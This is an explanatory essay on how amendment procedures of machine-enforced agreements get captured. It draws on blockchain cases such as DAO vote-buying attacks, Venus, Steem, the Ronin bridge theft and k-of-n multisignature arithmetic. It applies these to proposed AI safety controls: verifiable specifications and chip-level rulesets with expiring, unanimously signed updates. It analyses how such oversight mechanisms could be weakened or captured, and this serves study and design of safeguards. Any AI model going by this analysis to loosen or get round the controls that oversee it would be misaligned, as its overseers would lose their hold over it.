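# Capture of the amendment procedure in machine-enforced agreements

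## How machine-enforced agreements work and how they are changed

In a machine-enforced agreement, software or hardware carries out the terms without a court or official deciding each case. Most examples in daily use are blockchain programs that hold money and pay it out when conditions written in code are met. Researchers have proposed similar arrangements for artificial intelligence, in which an AI system must provably satisfy a safety rule before it acts, or the chips it runs on block forbidden work. Such an agreement needs an amendment procedure, which is the set of steps and permissions by which people can change the enforced rules. Whoever controls that procedure can remove a rule without breaking it. One party or a small group captures the procedure if it gains that control without the consent the agreement requires.

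Most of the evidence on capture comes from blockchains, where machines already enforce agreements among strangers with real money at stake.

### Smart contracts and replaceable code

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, with no single operator. Ethereum, the leading blockchain for running programs, stores payments and also programs, which are called smart contracts. Each contract has its own address, can hold money, and runs when someone sends a transaction to that address and pays a fee for the computation. A simple contract might hold a buyer's deposit and release it to the seller once both have signed. *A Large-Scale Exploratory Study on the Proxy Pattern in Ethereum* (Ebrahimi, Adams and colleagues, 2024) counted 50.8 million contracts on Ethereum up to September 2022. Once a developer has put a contract on the chain, nobody can alter its code, not even the developer.

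Software has faults, however, so developers found ways around this. The most popular is to split the contract in two:

1. The user sends a call to a contract known as the proxy, at an address that never changes.
2. The proxy looks up, in its own storage, the address of a second contract (the logic contract), which contains the actual rules.
3. The proxy forwards the call with an Ethereum instruction named *delegatecall*, which runs the logic contract's code on the proxy's data. Balances and permissions stay in the proxy, and the rules for handling them come from the other contract.
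4. The result goes back to the user through the proxy.

To change the rules, a developer puts a new logic contract on the chain, and someone with permission overwrites the address stored in the proxy. The next user calls the same address and finds the same balances, but is now subject to different rules. Programmers call this an upgradeable contract.

Whoever has permission to overwrite that address can change the agreement. The simplest arrangement is an administrator key, a secret number whose holder can sign the change alone. A multisignature requires *k* of *n* named key holders to sign. The permission can also belong to another contract, which acts only on the result of a vote. A user who calls the proxy gets the same service in all these cases and has to inspect the code to find out which one applies. In one standard design, the upgrade function is in the logic contract, so an amendment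 also replaces the amendment procedure.

Ebrahimi and colleagues counted 14.2 percent of all Ethereum contracts as proxies. About two thirds of those proxies forward calls to code that stays fixed, while 32.2 percent allow someone to replace the code. Proxies handle a disproportionate share of traffic because users call them more often than other contracts, and their use was still rising when the data ended.

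### One change, from proposal to execution

A decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) is a body whose members vote on changes that code then carries out. Members usually get votes by holding governance tokens, which can be traded. Compound, a lending service on Ethereum, works this way with a token called COMP.

Tally (2021), a website that displays DAO votes, records a routine Compound proposal of 14 April 2021 to change the timing of votes. At that time, voting opened one block after a proposal appeared and lasted 17,280 blocks, or 2.63 days. A block is a batch of transactions, and one came about every 13 seconds. The proposer wanted voting to open after two days and last three. People had been asking for time before a vote to check the proposal's code and to move their tokens or reassign their votes. The change evidently went through, because Compound's documentation now gives those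 times.

A proposal consists of a description in ordinary language and the code that the governance contract will run if the vote passes (Ma, Jiang and colleagues, 2024, *Demystifying the DAO Governance Process*). In the April 2021 case, the code consisted of two function calls, one to set the delay before voting and one to set the length of the vote. Under Compound's present rules, a proposer needs an address with at least 25,000 COMP of voting power, which can include votes delegated by other holders. Holders who delegate their votes keep their tokens. *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on DAOs, notes that delegating also spares them the transaction fees and the work of following every proposal.

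After the two-day review, the contract records how many votes each address has, and voting begins. To pass, a proposal needs a majority and at least 400,000 votes in favour. This minimum, called the quorum, keeps a handful of voters from changing the rules while others aren't paying attention.

The next step is certification, the check that the vote met the conditions. An official body does this in a national election, but in a DAO like Compound the contract does it. Anyone can call the relevant function, and the contract then compares the tally with its rules and moves a successful proposal into a queue.

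The queue is part of a timelock, which is code that enforces a fixed wait between the approval of a change and its taking effect. Compound's lasts two days, according to Boardroom, a company that follows DAO governance, and people who dislike the change can withdraw their money during that time. In the standard code library that OpenZeppelin publishes, the timelock executes the proposal instead of the voting contract, so it must hold the assets that the DAO governs. After the wait, anyone can trigger execution, and the new values apply immediately. The whole process takes at least seven days.

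Some DAOs rely on people to carry out their members' votes. Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, examined 48 active DAOs with large treasuries. In 24 of them, members vote on the blockchain, much as in Compound. In the other 24, they vote on Snapshot, an outside service that charges voters nothing, and a trusted party then enters the result on the chain. That party is almost always a multisignature group, and it can decline to act. In these DAOs, the code enforces what a few signatories approve, and members rely on them to follow the vote. Eleven of the DAOs that vote on the chain also have a veto holder, which can cancel a change but cannot make one.

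### Specifications for AI systems

The AI counterpart of a contract's code is a specification, an exact, checkable statement of what a system must or must not do. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of designs that would provide a mathematical guarantee that a system meets its specification. In these designs, a world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces evidence, ideally a proof, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

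One example is a machine that makes DNA to order. The specification requires it to reject sequences that could help someone produce a pathogen or a toxin, and to accept useful ones. The world model describes how molecular structure relates to disease. For each sequence, the system must establish that the risk is below a cautious bound.

The formal version has four elements:

- A policy π is the AI system's rule for choosing actions, given everything it has observed and done so far.
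- A world model *m* takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. It returns a set because the modellers may not know which distribution is correct.
- A specification ψ assigns to each pair of policy and world model a number ψ(π, *m*) between 0 and 1.
- A verifier V computes or estimates that number, possibly as a range.

The system counts as guaranteed safe if V(π, *m*) falls within a set of permissible values. If ψ is the probability that the DNA machine ever makes a dangerous sequence, the permissible values might be those below one in a million. The strongest guarantee is a formal proof that the system always meets the specification. Weaker guarantees are a sound upper limit on the probability of a violation, and an estimate that converges on such a limit as the computer runs longer. Under the definition, the specification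 should also express society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally after collective deliberation, and the world model should cover every future effect that bears on the specification.

Dalrymple and colleagues expect such certificates to help parties who do not trust one another, because each party could read the specification and check the proof for itself, much as states have ratified nuclear treaties because they could verify each other's conduct. A specification used this way is in effect the text of an agreement. Its parties can amend it by rewriting ψ, replacing the world model, enlarging the permissible set or swapping the verifier.

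*The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a list of research priorities from a conference of more than a hundred participants, distinguishes verification, which establishes that a system meets its specification, from validation, which establishes that the specification and the finished system meet the needs of users or society. After a weakening (a change that lets the system do something the old rules forbade), the system can still pass verification against the new rules. Catching the weakening would require validation, which a proof checker does not perform.

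### Rules built into chips

A specification binds only those who run the system under it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes building enforcement into the chips that developers use to train and run AI models. Each chip would share a tamper-proof enclosure with a simpler processor, called the guarantee processor, and all data and instructions to and from the chip would pass through it. Any attempt to open the enclosure would erase the secret keys inside, and could also permanently disable the chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

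The guarantee processor could sign statements about what the chip has done, for instance that a developer trained a certain model with less than a stated amount of computation, without revealing any other details. Others could check these statements from afar, which makes this a form of remote attestation. The processor could also enforce a ruleset, for example by stopping any training run above a certain size that lacks particular safety features. The designers leave open who would set and change that ruleset, and the options they consider range from the chip's owner to a quorum of states signing each update. They treat pure verification, with no enforcement on the chip, as a serious alternative, partly because governments may see binding rules as a loss of sovereignty. Enforcement also could not bind every state permanently, because a state that can manufacture chips could gradually leave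 the agreement by making chips without the mechanism.

Smart contracts, upgradeable contracts and DAOs already exist at scale. Pahari and colleagues put the value held in blockchain finance at more than 150 billion dollars. Guaranteed-safe AI is a research agenda. Some of its ingredients are in use, such as hand-built formal models for aircraft controllers, but its more ambitious applications, like an AI that plans how to stabilise the climate with proven bounds on the damage, were hopes when the paper appeared. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees were also still a proposal in April 2025, when Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, called them a "proposed technology". Some AI chips already had related encryption and attestation features, although Nvidia's versions did not yet support jobs spread over several chips. Lessons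 for AI agreements between states therefore come from design documents and from analogy with blockchains.

### No judge between the vote and the effect

In ordinary law, adopting an amendment and putting it into effect are separate events, and a court can intervene between them or afterwards. A shareholder who believes that the majority rewrote a company's rules to rob the minority can ask a judge to consider the purpose of the change as well as the vote count. When a DAO votes on the blockchain, the contract can check only the count. Pahari and colleagues identify this as a security weakness of such DAOs, because a malicious proposal that meets the rules takes effect like any other.

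In October 2023, a DAO named Synthetify lost 230,000 dollars to an attacker who did not have to break into anything. The attacker submitted a proposal to seize the organization's assets. According to Ma and colleagues, no member took an active part or stopped the proposal during the seven days of voting, and the contract then executed it.

The contrast with law is not total. Courts can still pursue the people involved, and SuperRare, a DAO that elects its multisignature holders, checks candidates' identities so that it can prosecute them if they misbehave. But prosecution comes after the money has moved, and it requires knowing who the offender is. Designers can also build review into the procedure. They can give someone a veto, or they can use a system like the one at SuperRare and Cow Protocol, in which anyone may assert the result of an off-chain vote and anyone may challenge the assertion,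 with both sides putting up collateral. Token holders of a different project then decide who is right, and the loser forfeits the collateral. This system works somewhat like a court, but it checks only whether the asserted result is correct, so a fairly counted vote for a ruinous change would pass. A veto holder could block that change, but could also block a good one.

Despite these exceptions, I think a machine-enforced agreement generally gets only the review that its designers wrote into it beforehand. The same would apply to AI chips that accept any ruleset with enough valid signatures.

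### Why not forbid changes altogether?

A contract that nobody can change has no amendment procedure to capture, but it keeps any flaw for as long as it runs, and the first version of a program is rarely right. *USCSA* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes two flaws that led to large thefts. In 2016 thieves took more than 60 million dollars' worth of Ethereum's currency from an early organization named The DAO, using a flaw that let them call a withdrawal function again before the contract had recorded the first withdrawal. In May 2025 attackers used a fault in a shared code library to take more than 220 million dollars from Cetus, a blockchain trading service.

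AI rules can also go out of date without any mistake in the code. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate how fast this can happen. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof covering *n* steps justifies a confidence of (1 − ε)ⁿ that the system will meet its specification in the real world. With ε at one in a thousand, that confidence is 99 percent over ten steps and 37 percent over a thousand, even if the proof is flawless. Someone therefore has to be able to correct the model as evidence comes in. Petrie and colleagues want updateable chip rules for much the same reason, since nobody can list today the risks that later AI systems will pose. They suggest that a chip might have to install an update every three months or stop working.

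Even when everyone involved is honest, an upgrade can introduce a flaw as well as repair one, so Li and colleagues built a tool that compares successive versions of upgradeable contracts. Compound had this problem with a failed upgrade to its oracle, the component that feeds outside prices into the contracts. Correcting it through the ordinary procedure would take at least seven days.

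## What counts as capture

An agreement specifies whose consent is needed to change it, for example a majority of token holders or five of seven named signatories. Whoever can change the rules without that consent has captured the procedure, even before using that power. a16z crypto's *DAO governance attacks, and how to avoid them*, an essay from a venture investor's research arm, describes an attacker who slowly collects tokens in many anonymous accounts. Ownership looks healthily dispersed until the accounts vote together.

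Breaking a rule differs from capture because it leaves the rule in place. A developer that hides chips to train a larger model than a treaty allows has violated the treaty. If the developer instead gets the limit raised without the other parties' consent, it has captured the treaty and does not need to hide the chips.

Exploiting a bug in the enforcing code is not always capture. In October 2022, an attacker withdrew about $2.4 million from Temple DAO through a contract function that anyone could call. This was theft rather than capture, because it left the rules unchanged. Three months earlier, an attacker had used a bug at Audius, a music-streaming service, to gain $6.1 million worth of governance tokens and control of the DAO. This did amount to capture, although the response team used the same bug to take back control within hours. *SoK* records both incidents.

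A change that some members dislike is not capture if the people entitled to approve it did so. DigixDAO's token holders voted to dissolve the organization and return the money in its treasury, which was worth more than all the tokens together. Members who wanted the project to continue lost the vote, but they received the same amount per token as everyone else.

In a deadlock, nobody can change the rules, not even the people entitled to. Members of Indexed Finance, a portfolio-management project, came close to choosing a deadlock in November 2023, after an attacker bought enough votes to seize the tokens in the project's timelock. Their only defence was a proposal, already under way, to hand the timelock to a contract that nobody controlled, which would have made the tokens permanently inaccessible. Neither side wanted that, and the attacker withdrew in return for about $10,000.

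### Weakening

Capture concerns who can change the rules, which is separate from whether a change weakens them. Let B(R) be the set of behaviours that the rules R permit. A change from R to R′ is a weakening if B(R′) contains at least one behaviour that B(R) does not. In the simplest case, the set grows. For example, if a DNA-making machine must keep the risk of a dangerous product below one in a million, raising the limit to one in 100,000 permits everything the old limit did and more. A change that permits one new behaviour and forbids ten others is also a weakening, because anyone who relied on the old prohibition has lost it.

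Capture and weakening can occur separately. All the parties may agree to weaken the rules, and whoever captures the amendment procedure may tighten them, for instance to shut out rivals.

### When capture pays

a16z crypto treats an attacker's profit as the value of the attack minus the cost of acquiring votes and the cost of using them, and advises designers to keep the result negative. The attacker can also sell the tokens afterwards. *The vulnerable nature of decentralized governance in DeFi* tracked governance tokens and found exactly this habit: the 2023 study reports that holders often use them for a single action and then sell. Capture therefore pays when

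V > C + E − R

where V is the value obtainable through the change, C the cost of the votes, E the cost of carrying out the attack, and R what the attacker recovers afterwards. R is uncertain, since a successful attack usually sinks the token's price. *SoK* notes that an attacker may be able to hedge this risk with derivatives, or avoid it by borrowing the tokens.

Suppose a DAO has 100 million tokens priced at one dollar, and $6 million of other currencies in its treasury. Holders of five million tokens usually vote, which matches the 5 percent average that *SoK* found across 26 DAOs. An attacker buys 5.1 million tokens at an average of $1.20 each, because the buying pushes up the price. The attack costs another $100,000 to carry out. If it succeeds, the price collapses and the attacker sells the tokens at 30 cents each. If it fails, the attacker can still sell them at 90 cents.

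| Millions of dollars | Attack succeeds | Attack fails |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the votes (C) | −6.12 | −6.12 |
| Carrying out the attack (E) | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Treasury (V) | +6.00 | 0 |
| Selling the tokens (R) | +1.53 | +4.59 |
| Result | +1.31 | −1.63 |

Without the resale, the attacker would spend $6.22 million to take $6 million. With the resale, the attack is profitable on average if its chance of success is above about 55 percent, so a veto holder who stopped half of all such attempts would make it unprofitable.

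Buying votes in a large DAO is expensive. *Blockchain Governance* (2024) estimated the cost at hundreds of millions of dollars for most proposals on four big platforms, assuming that existing voters did not react. But the three or four largest holders on each platform could already decide almost every vote without buying anything. Their cost would be the fall in value of the tokens they already own. A coalition with just over half the delegated votes can lose at most the value of its own tokens, so robbing the treasury could be rational once the treasury's outside assets exceed half the value of all delegated tokens. *SoK* found one DAO far above that threshold in early 2024, Ampleforth, whose outside assets were about five times the value of its delegated tokens. Gitcoin was fairly close, at 41 percent. According to *SoK*, there was no known case of a coalition doing this.

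Smaller projects can be very cheap to take over. Blockaid's *Governance Takeovers* counts at least seven takeovers between June and early August 2026, with losses of about $22 million. BonkDAO lost roughly $20 million to someone who had spent $4.4 million on votes, and BarnBridge's attacker turned a $600 position into about $777,000. These figures come from Blockaid, which sells protection against such attacks. The BarnBridge money came from the wallets of about 50 users who had years earlier given its contracts permission to move their funds, so V can be much larger than the treasury.

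The proposed AI agreements have no market in votes, and both V and C would be hard to estimate. V would be the value of doing what the rules forbid, and C would be whatever it takes to persuade, pressure or deceive enough signatories.

### Which attacks researchers count

*SoK* catalogued 28 incidents. Fourteen involved control of tokens, nine involved manipulation of voters or their software, nine involved faults in code, and four involved bribery. Eight incidents combined several methods. The catalogue is deliberately broad and includes a bug on the voting website Tally that turned votes against proposals into votes in favour for more than three months in 2021, although there is no evidence that this changed any result.

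Pahari and colleagues counted 16 of the 28 as "governance attacks", meaning that a change in the governance mechanism would have prevented them. Six came from bugs in a governance contract. The other ten were attempts to acquire enough tokens, and five of those failed. The researchers excluded spam and disguised proposals, which they blame on members' lack of diligence, and bribery, which they think no governance framework can eliminate.

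This sorts attacks by remedy, which is useful to someone designing a DAO, but I don't think it identifies capture, and it applies its standard unevenly. No framework can eliminate vote buying while tokens trade freely, yet token purchases stay on the list because a veto could have stopped particular ones. Vetoes have also stopped disguised proposals and bribed votes. In July 2022 an attacker hid a bid for Yam Finance's $3.1 million treasury behind a bogus description, and the project's team cancelled it. At Venus, a veto stopped a bribed vote. Vetoes can fail against such attacks, since an attacker can also bribe or deceive the veto holder, but they can fail against token purchases too. At Yuan Finance, an attacker with 4 percent of the tokens passed a proposal that moved governance to their own contract, and the veto holder did not cancel it.

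The six bugs do not fit Pahari and colleagues' description of governance attacks as possible "even if we assume bug-free implementations". They still count as captures if the bug gave someone the power to amend, as at Audius. Disguised proposals also count, because a voter who approves a description has not consented to code that does something else. Bribery is harder to classify, because a bribed voter may know exactly what the proposal does.

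### Venus and the cancelled majority

Venus is a lending service on the blockchain Binance Smart Chain. In September 2021 a group calling itself Team Bravo proposed to take over development and receive 1.9 million XVS, the project's token, then worth about $60.8 million. The group promised 900,000 of these to its supporters. According to ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, the proposal won by 1.29 million votes to 1.19 million.

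If each token carried one vote, an equal split would have given supporters about $22 per token, and they could have kept the tokens, which traded at about $32 each. Team Bravo would have paid them from the money their votes released. In the cost condition, V was more than twice C.

The Venus developers cancelled the result of the vote, using the address that had put the project's contracts on the chain. Robert Leshner, Compound's founder, had just announced the first hostile takeover of a protocol. In his next message, he asked about the developers, "they have that power?" (ForkLog, *Venus Project developers cancel vote to regain control of the project*). The Venus team said it wanted to keep anonymous individuals from controlling the protocol, while many members complained of centralized governance (ChainCatcher, 2021).

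Who captured the procedure depends on what the agreement was, but it is hard to find a reading that condemns only one side. If the agreement was only the code, neither side did anything wrong, because Team Bravo had the majority it needed and the code also let the developers cancel the result. If the agreement was the members' understanding that token holders would govern Venus for their common benefit, both sides departed from it, because Team Bravo's majority was paid from the common funds and members had not known about the developers' veto.

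The cancellation was not itself capture, because a power to cancel proposals cannot introduce a new rule. That power could still produce deadlock if its holder cancelled every proposal, including any to remove the power.

### Steem and the customers' coins

Steem is a blockchain built for social media. Its coin holders elect the block producers, called witnesses, who run it and can change its rules. Li, Palanisamy and colleagues explain in *How Hard is Takeover in DPoS Blockchains?* that 20 of the 21 witness seats go to the candidates with the most votes, and that a rule change needs approval from 17 witnesses. Each holder can vote for up to 30 candidates, and each vote carries the holder's full weight. The largest bloc can therefore fill all 20 seats.

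Steemit, the company that launched Steem, held coins from before the public launch. These made up about a fifth of the supply by that account and 30 percent according to a16z crypto. Steemit had promised not to use them in these elections, but no code enforced the promise. A community member quoted in Brave New Coin's *Steemit takes control as exchanges reject a hostile takeover* called it a "social contract".

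In February 2020 Justin Sun, founder of a rival blockchain named Tron, bought Steemit and its coins. He did not repeat the promise. On 24 February the witnesses changed the software so that those coins could no longer vote. On 2 March, according to The Block's *Tron takeover?*, three exchanges, Binance, Huobi and Poloniex, committed more than 42 million coins' worth of voting power to Sun's side. The exchanges were holding these coins for their customers (DSHR's Blog, 2020). Within an hour, accounts under Sun's control had replaced all the elected witnesses. The new witnesses promptly reversed the 24 February change.

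Binance and Huobi denied taking bribes and withdrew their votes the next day. Sun said he had never intended a takeover. But he won in the end, and Li and colleagues write that the original community had to leave the blockchain it had maintained for years.

The vote count on 2 March was correct, but the owners of the deposited coins had not agreed to their use in the vote. Steem's code weights votes by the coins in an account and has no information about who owns them. If the right to vote belongs to the owner of a coin, this was capture, and would have been even if Sun had made the network better.

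The witnesses' conduct is more debatable. They used their power over the rules to disable votes that could have removed them from office. CoinDesk's *Steem Community Mobilizes Popular Vote in Battle With Justin Sun* reproduces messages in which Sun called this a violation of the "sanctity of private property". His objection had merit, since 17 witnesses could do the same to any holder. The witnesses argued that they were only enforcing Steemit's promise about the coins. The freeze also shows how people in control of a procedure can entrench themselves by tightening a rule.

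### Is a bought majority legitimate?

If Sun had relied only on coins he had paid for, the case against him would have rested on another party's promise. The case for accepting a bought majority is that the sellers agreed to the price, everyone who joins a DAO with tradable tokens can know that votes are bought and sold, and a buyer who holds half the tokens has more at stake in the project's success than anyone else. In practice, a16z crypto argues, a market cannot distinguish attackers from people who want to contribute, because both will pay rising prices for large quantities of tokens. A ban on bought majorities would exclude a project's most committed backers.

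The opposing argument is that a seller's consent covers only the seller's own stake. In the worked example, the treasury holds six cents for every token in existence. The attacker takes all of it after buying about one token in twenty, and the other holders receive nothing. They also can't rely on one another for defence. *Perils of current DAO governance* (2024) observes that voting against a wealthy bidder costs a fee, so each holder does better by abstaining, and better still by selling. A buyer who sells straight after the vote also has little reason to care whether the project succeeds.

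Build Finance lost $470,000 in February 2022 after a token holder passed a proposal that let him create new tokens. *Who Controls a DAO?* says that if code is law, no election can be illegitimate. The essay contrasts this with company law, under which managers who loot the company breach their duty to its shareholders.

I find the second argument stronger where a change takes something from members who did not agree to it, and the first stronger elsewhere. *SoK* draws a similar line for coalitions: a majority is attacking the other holders if it keeps the treasury for itself, but not if it divides the treasury among all holders in proportion. By that test, DigixDAO's dissolution would have been legitimate even if someone had bought tokens to bring it about, but the Build Finance vote was illegitimate.

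The test works best for money. Steem's holders kept their coins but lost their say over the network, and there is no obvious way to define a proportional share of that say. A weaker AI safety rule could apply equally to every signatory and still expose them all to a risk that some had refused. An AI safety agreement would need to state in advance which changes a majority can make and which require everyone's consent.

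## How many approvers a change should need

Majority rule and unanimity can both be implemented as a *k*-of-*n* multisignature, in which a change needs signatures from *k* of the *n* keys. Anyone who controls *k* keys can force a change. The blocking minority, the smallest group that can stop a change by withholding consent, is *n* − *k* + 1, because that leaves only *k* − 1 others to sign. With nine approvers and a threshold of five, it takes five keys to force a change and five to block one. At a threshold of eight, an attacker needs eight keys to force a change, but any two approvers can block every change, including a fix for a dangerous bug.

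Suppose an attacker has probability *p* of obtaining each key, and that obtaining one makes the others no easier to get. The probability of obtaining at least *k* keys is then the binomial sum

P(capture) = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for i from k to n

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose *i* keys out of *n*. For five of nine keys and a *p* of 10 percent, the term for exactly five keys is 126 × 0.1⁵ × 0.9⁴, or 0.083 percent. The terms for six to nine keys add very little, and the total is 0.089 percent, about one chance in 1,100.

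The same sum gives the risk of deadlock if *p* stands for the probability that an approver is missing or refuses to sign, and *n* − *k* + 1 takes the place of *k*. With 10 percent for both probabilities, nine approvers face these risks:

| Signatures needed | Risk of capture | Keys that can block | Risk of deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.3% | 7 | 0.0003% |
| 5 | 0.09% | 5 | 0.09% |
| 7 | 0.0003% | 3 | 5.3% |
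| 8 | 0.000008% | 2 | 23% |
| 9 | 0.0000001% | 1 | 61% |

Raising the requirement from seven signatures to nine increases the risk of deadlock from one in twenty to more than one in two, while reducing a risk of capture that was already only three in a million. These figures assume the illustrative 10 percent, but at other plausible values the increase in deadlock risk is also much larger than the reduction in capture risk.

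Bruce Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* describes how the International Association for Cryptologic Research lost access to the result of its 2025 online election. Three trustees each held part of the key, and decrypting the result required all three parts, so that no two trustees could collude. One trustee, Moti Yung, lost his part, and the association had to hold the election again, this time requiring only two of the three parts. Heise's news report *WTF* describes the new threshold as a slight weakening of security. If each trustee has a 10 percent chance of colluding and a 10 percent chance of losing his part, the new threshold raises the risk of successful collusion from 0.1 to 2.8 percent and lowers the risk of a lock-out from 27 to 2.8 percent. The association could rerun its election, but an upgradeable contract keeps its current rules permanently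 if too many of its signatories lose their keys.

### Keys that fall together

The binomial sum is accurate only if the keys are independent. If one organization in effect controls five of the nine keys, an attacker who breaks into it gets all the signatures needed, and the risk of capture is 10 percent instead of 0.09 percent. If the organization controls four, the attacker still needs at least one of the other five. The chance of getting one is 41 percent, so the overall risk is about 4 percent.

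Ronin is a blockchain that the company Sky Mavis created for its game Axie Infinity. Players moved money between Ronin and Ethereum over a bridge, a program that holds deposits on one chain while matching tokens circulate on the other. In early 2022, a withdrawal from the bridge needed signatures from five of nine computers called validators, four of which Sky Mavis ran. The validators' keys were used to release money, not to rewrite rules, but an amendment procedure with the same signature arrangement would have been open to the same attack.

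The attackers approached Sky Mavis staff through LinkedIn, according to The Block. They took one engineer through several rounds of interviews, then sent him a generous job offer in a PDF file that contained spyware. The spyware gave them access to the company's four validators. Axie DAO, a separate organization, ran the validator that supplied the fifth signature. Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) traces this signature to November 2021, when Sky Mavis asked the DAO for help with heavy traffic and the DAO allowed the company to sign transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission. On 23 March 2022 the attackers used the five signatures to take 173,600 ether and 25.5 million dollar-backed tokens, together worth about $622 million according to Fortune (2022). Sky Mavis noticed the theft six days later, when a user reported that he could not withdraw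 5,000 ether. The FBI attributed the theft to the Lazarus Group, a team of North Korean hackers.

Sky Mavis chose a threshold of five because some validators kept falling behind the chain, so a higher threshold might have delayed withdrawals. After the theft it raised the threshold to eight. This made forgery much harder, but it also let Sky Mavis, with its four validators, block every withdrawal by itself. Ronin's *Back to Building*, the company's post-mortem, reports an increase to 11 validators, with a target of 21 within three months and more than 100 eventually. Extra validators help only if different people control them, so the company's explanation that the theft happened because there were too few is incomplete. If Sky Mavis ran 11 of 21 validators and the threshold were 11, one infected computer could still be enough to forge a withdrawal.

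Elections can also produce approvers who act together. Steem required approval from 17 of its 21 witnesses, so any five could block a change. This gave no protection against Justin Sun's changes, because 20 of the witnesses were elected with votes from the same coins.

In token votes, the Nakamoto coefficient, the smallest number of addresses that together hold more than half the votes, gives a rough idea of how many independent approvers there are. Among the DAOs that *SoK* examined in March 2024, it was 16 for the delegated votes at Uniswap, a large trading service, and 12 at Compound. In three DAOs it was one, so a single delegate could decide any vote. The real figures may be lower, because one person can own several addresses.

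Designers of AI chips could try to build independence into the hardware. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could each design and manufacture a guarantee processor for the same chip, which would lock if the processors' outputs differed. An attacker would have to corrupt both processors, and a country outside the blocs could rely on the chip as long as it trusted the blocs not to collude. The second processor might raise the cost of the security measures from about 5 percent of the chip's cost to about 10 percent. However, a fault in either processor would lock the chip, and both would depend on the same tamper-proof enclosure unless the blocs put one enclosure inside another.

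### Veto holders

A change goes through if a veto holder doesn't respond, but is held up if an approver doesn't. Adding a veto holder therefore adds no risk of deadlock through absence, but it protects an organization only while the veto holder is paying attention to proposed changes.

Pahari and colleagues studied how common this safeguard was among the Ethereum DAOs with the largest treasuries in May 2024. They left out DAOs that restrict decisions to insiders and those that had held no vote in the previous six months. For each of the remaining 48, they read the documentation and the governance contracts' code, which they took from Etherscan, a site that checks whether published source code matches the program on the blockchain. Their results therefore apply to large, active organizations, and *SoK* found that smaller ones tend to be more exposed.

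In 38 of the 48 DAOs, someone can cancel a proposal after it is submitted. The protection is weaker at Uniswap, Ampleforth and Origin, where that person is the proposer, who is unlikely to cancel their own attack. The 11 DAOs with on-chain votes and a veto holder are better protected, as are those that vote off-chain, where signatories can decline to carry out a result. Pahari and colleagues count 15 DAOs with no such oversight. Only 13 lack it entirely, so the count seems to include Lido and Frax, which each have one voting track with a veto holder and one without.

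The researchers then checked how many DAOs were open to the kind of attack that Compound suffered in July 2024. It had three ingredients:

- Anyone could buy votes. The attackers had gathered more than 680,000 tokens, about twice as many as members suspected.
- Members had already defeated two similar proposals and probably expected the third to fail as well. More than four fifths of the votes in favour arrived in the last 34 minutes, too late for anyone to respond, and the proposal passed by fewer than 50,000 votes.
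- Compound had no veto holder. Its members appointed one afterwards.

Seven DAOs in the survey had all three weaknesses: Uniswap, Radicle, Gitcoin, Silo, Ampleforth, Hop and Cryptex. Pahari and colleagues assessed the design of the procedure, not the profit from attacking it, which varies widely. In early 2024, Ampleforth was a far more tempting target than Uniswap because it had large outside assets, while Uniswap's treasury held only its own token. An attacker might still want control of Uniswap for other reasons, such as changing the terms on which it handles users' money.

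Pahari and colleagues conclude that veto holders make DAOs safer but also centralize them. Both effects appeared at Venus, where the developers saved the treasury by overriding the majority. *SoK* points out that a veto holder can block so many changes that members can adopt only those it tolerates, and that a badly written veto function can give its holder access to the treasury. A milder veto, which only prolongs the vote or requires its holder to give something up to use it, would limit the abuse. A longer vote would have helped Compound, where many members opposed the proposal but ran out of time. It would not have helped Synthetify, because no member was paying attention.

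A veto holder can also fail to use the veto, as happened at Yuan Finance. After taking control of the project's governance, an attacker created a practically unlimited number of tokens and exchanged them for other currencies worth about $282,000. The developers did veto later proposals that targeted the DAO's treasury. Pahari and colleagues conclude that a veto holder must know about every open proposal and recognize the malicious ones before they take effect. That is a lot to ask of volunteers. During the first attack on Indexed Finance in November 2023, the attacker sold his tokens before voting closed, so anyone could have cancelled his proposal. Nobody did, and voters only narrowly defeated it.

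The veto holder is usually a multisignature group with its own signing threshold. If four of its six members must sign a cancellation, three absent members can disable the veto. With a threshold of two, the group could respond faster, but two members could obstruct the whole organization. Cancellation should arguably be easier than amendment, because members can propose a wrongly cancelled change again, whereas stolen money is usually gone. This argument is weaker if the same two members can also cancel the second attempt.

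### Rules for AI chips that expire

Aarne and Petrie's proposed amendment procedure for AI chips with guarantee processors requires different numbers of approvers for different decisions. The approvers would be a small number of major states or groups of states. During assembly, the manufacturer would load their public keys into each guarantee processor. The processor would use these keys to check signatures, and would accept a new ruleset only if every approver had signed it.

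A clock on the device would enforce each ruleset's expiry date. The first versions might last only a month instead of three, so that everyone would install corrections quickly. A fraction of the approvers, such as a majority, could postpone the current rules' expiry so that a disagreement would not lock every chip.

A chip could also revert to a baseline ruleset instead of locking. This restrictive set of rules would permit any computation on a sufficiently small scale, and no later decision could take that permission away. Aarne and Petrie compare it to a bill of rights, but they expect it to be very difficult to build into early versions of the technology.

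With five approvers and majority extension, the scheme would work like this:

| Decision | Signatures needed | Approvers who can block it | Rules on the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt new rules | 5 of 5 | 1 | New rules |
| Extend the current rules | 3 of 5 | 3 | Current rules |
| No agreement on either | none | – | Baseline, or the chip locks |

Nobody could weaken the rules unless all five approvers consented. If an attacker had an independent 10 percent chance of obtaining each approver's key, the risk of capture would be one in 100,000.

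The drawback of requiring unanimity is that the approver most willing to take risks decides how strict new rules can be. Suppose a certain kind of training run carries an estimated annual risk of disaster of one in 5,000, and three approvers would tolerate risks of one in 1,000, one in 10,000 and one in a million. The first approver will veto a ban if the rules currently allow such runs, and the other two will veto permission if the rules already forbid them. Unanimity therefore protects whatever rules are already in force, so its value depends heavily on how strict the first ruleset was.

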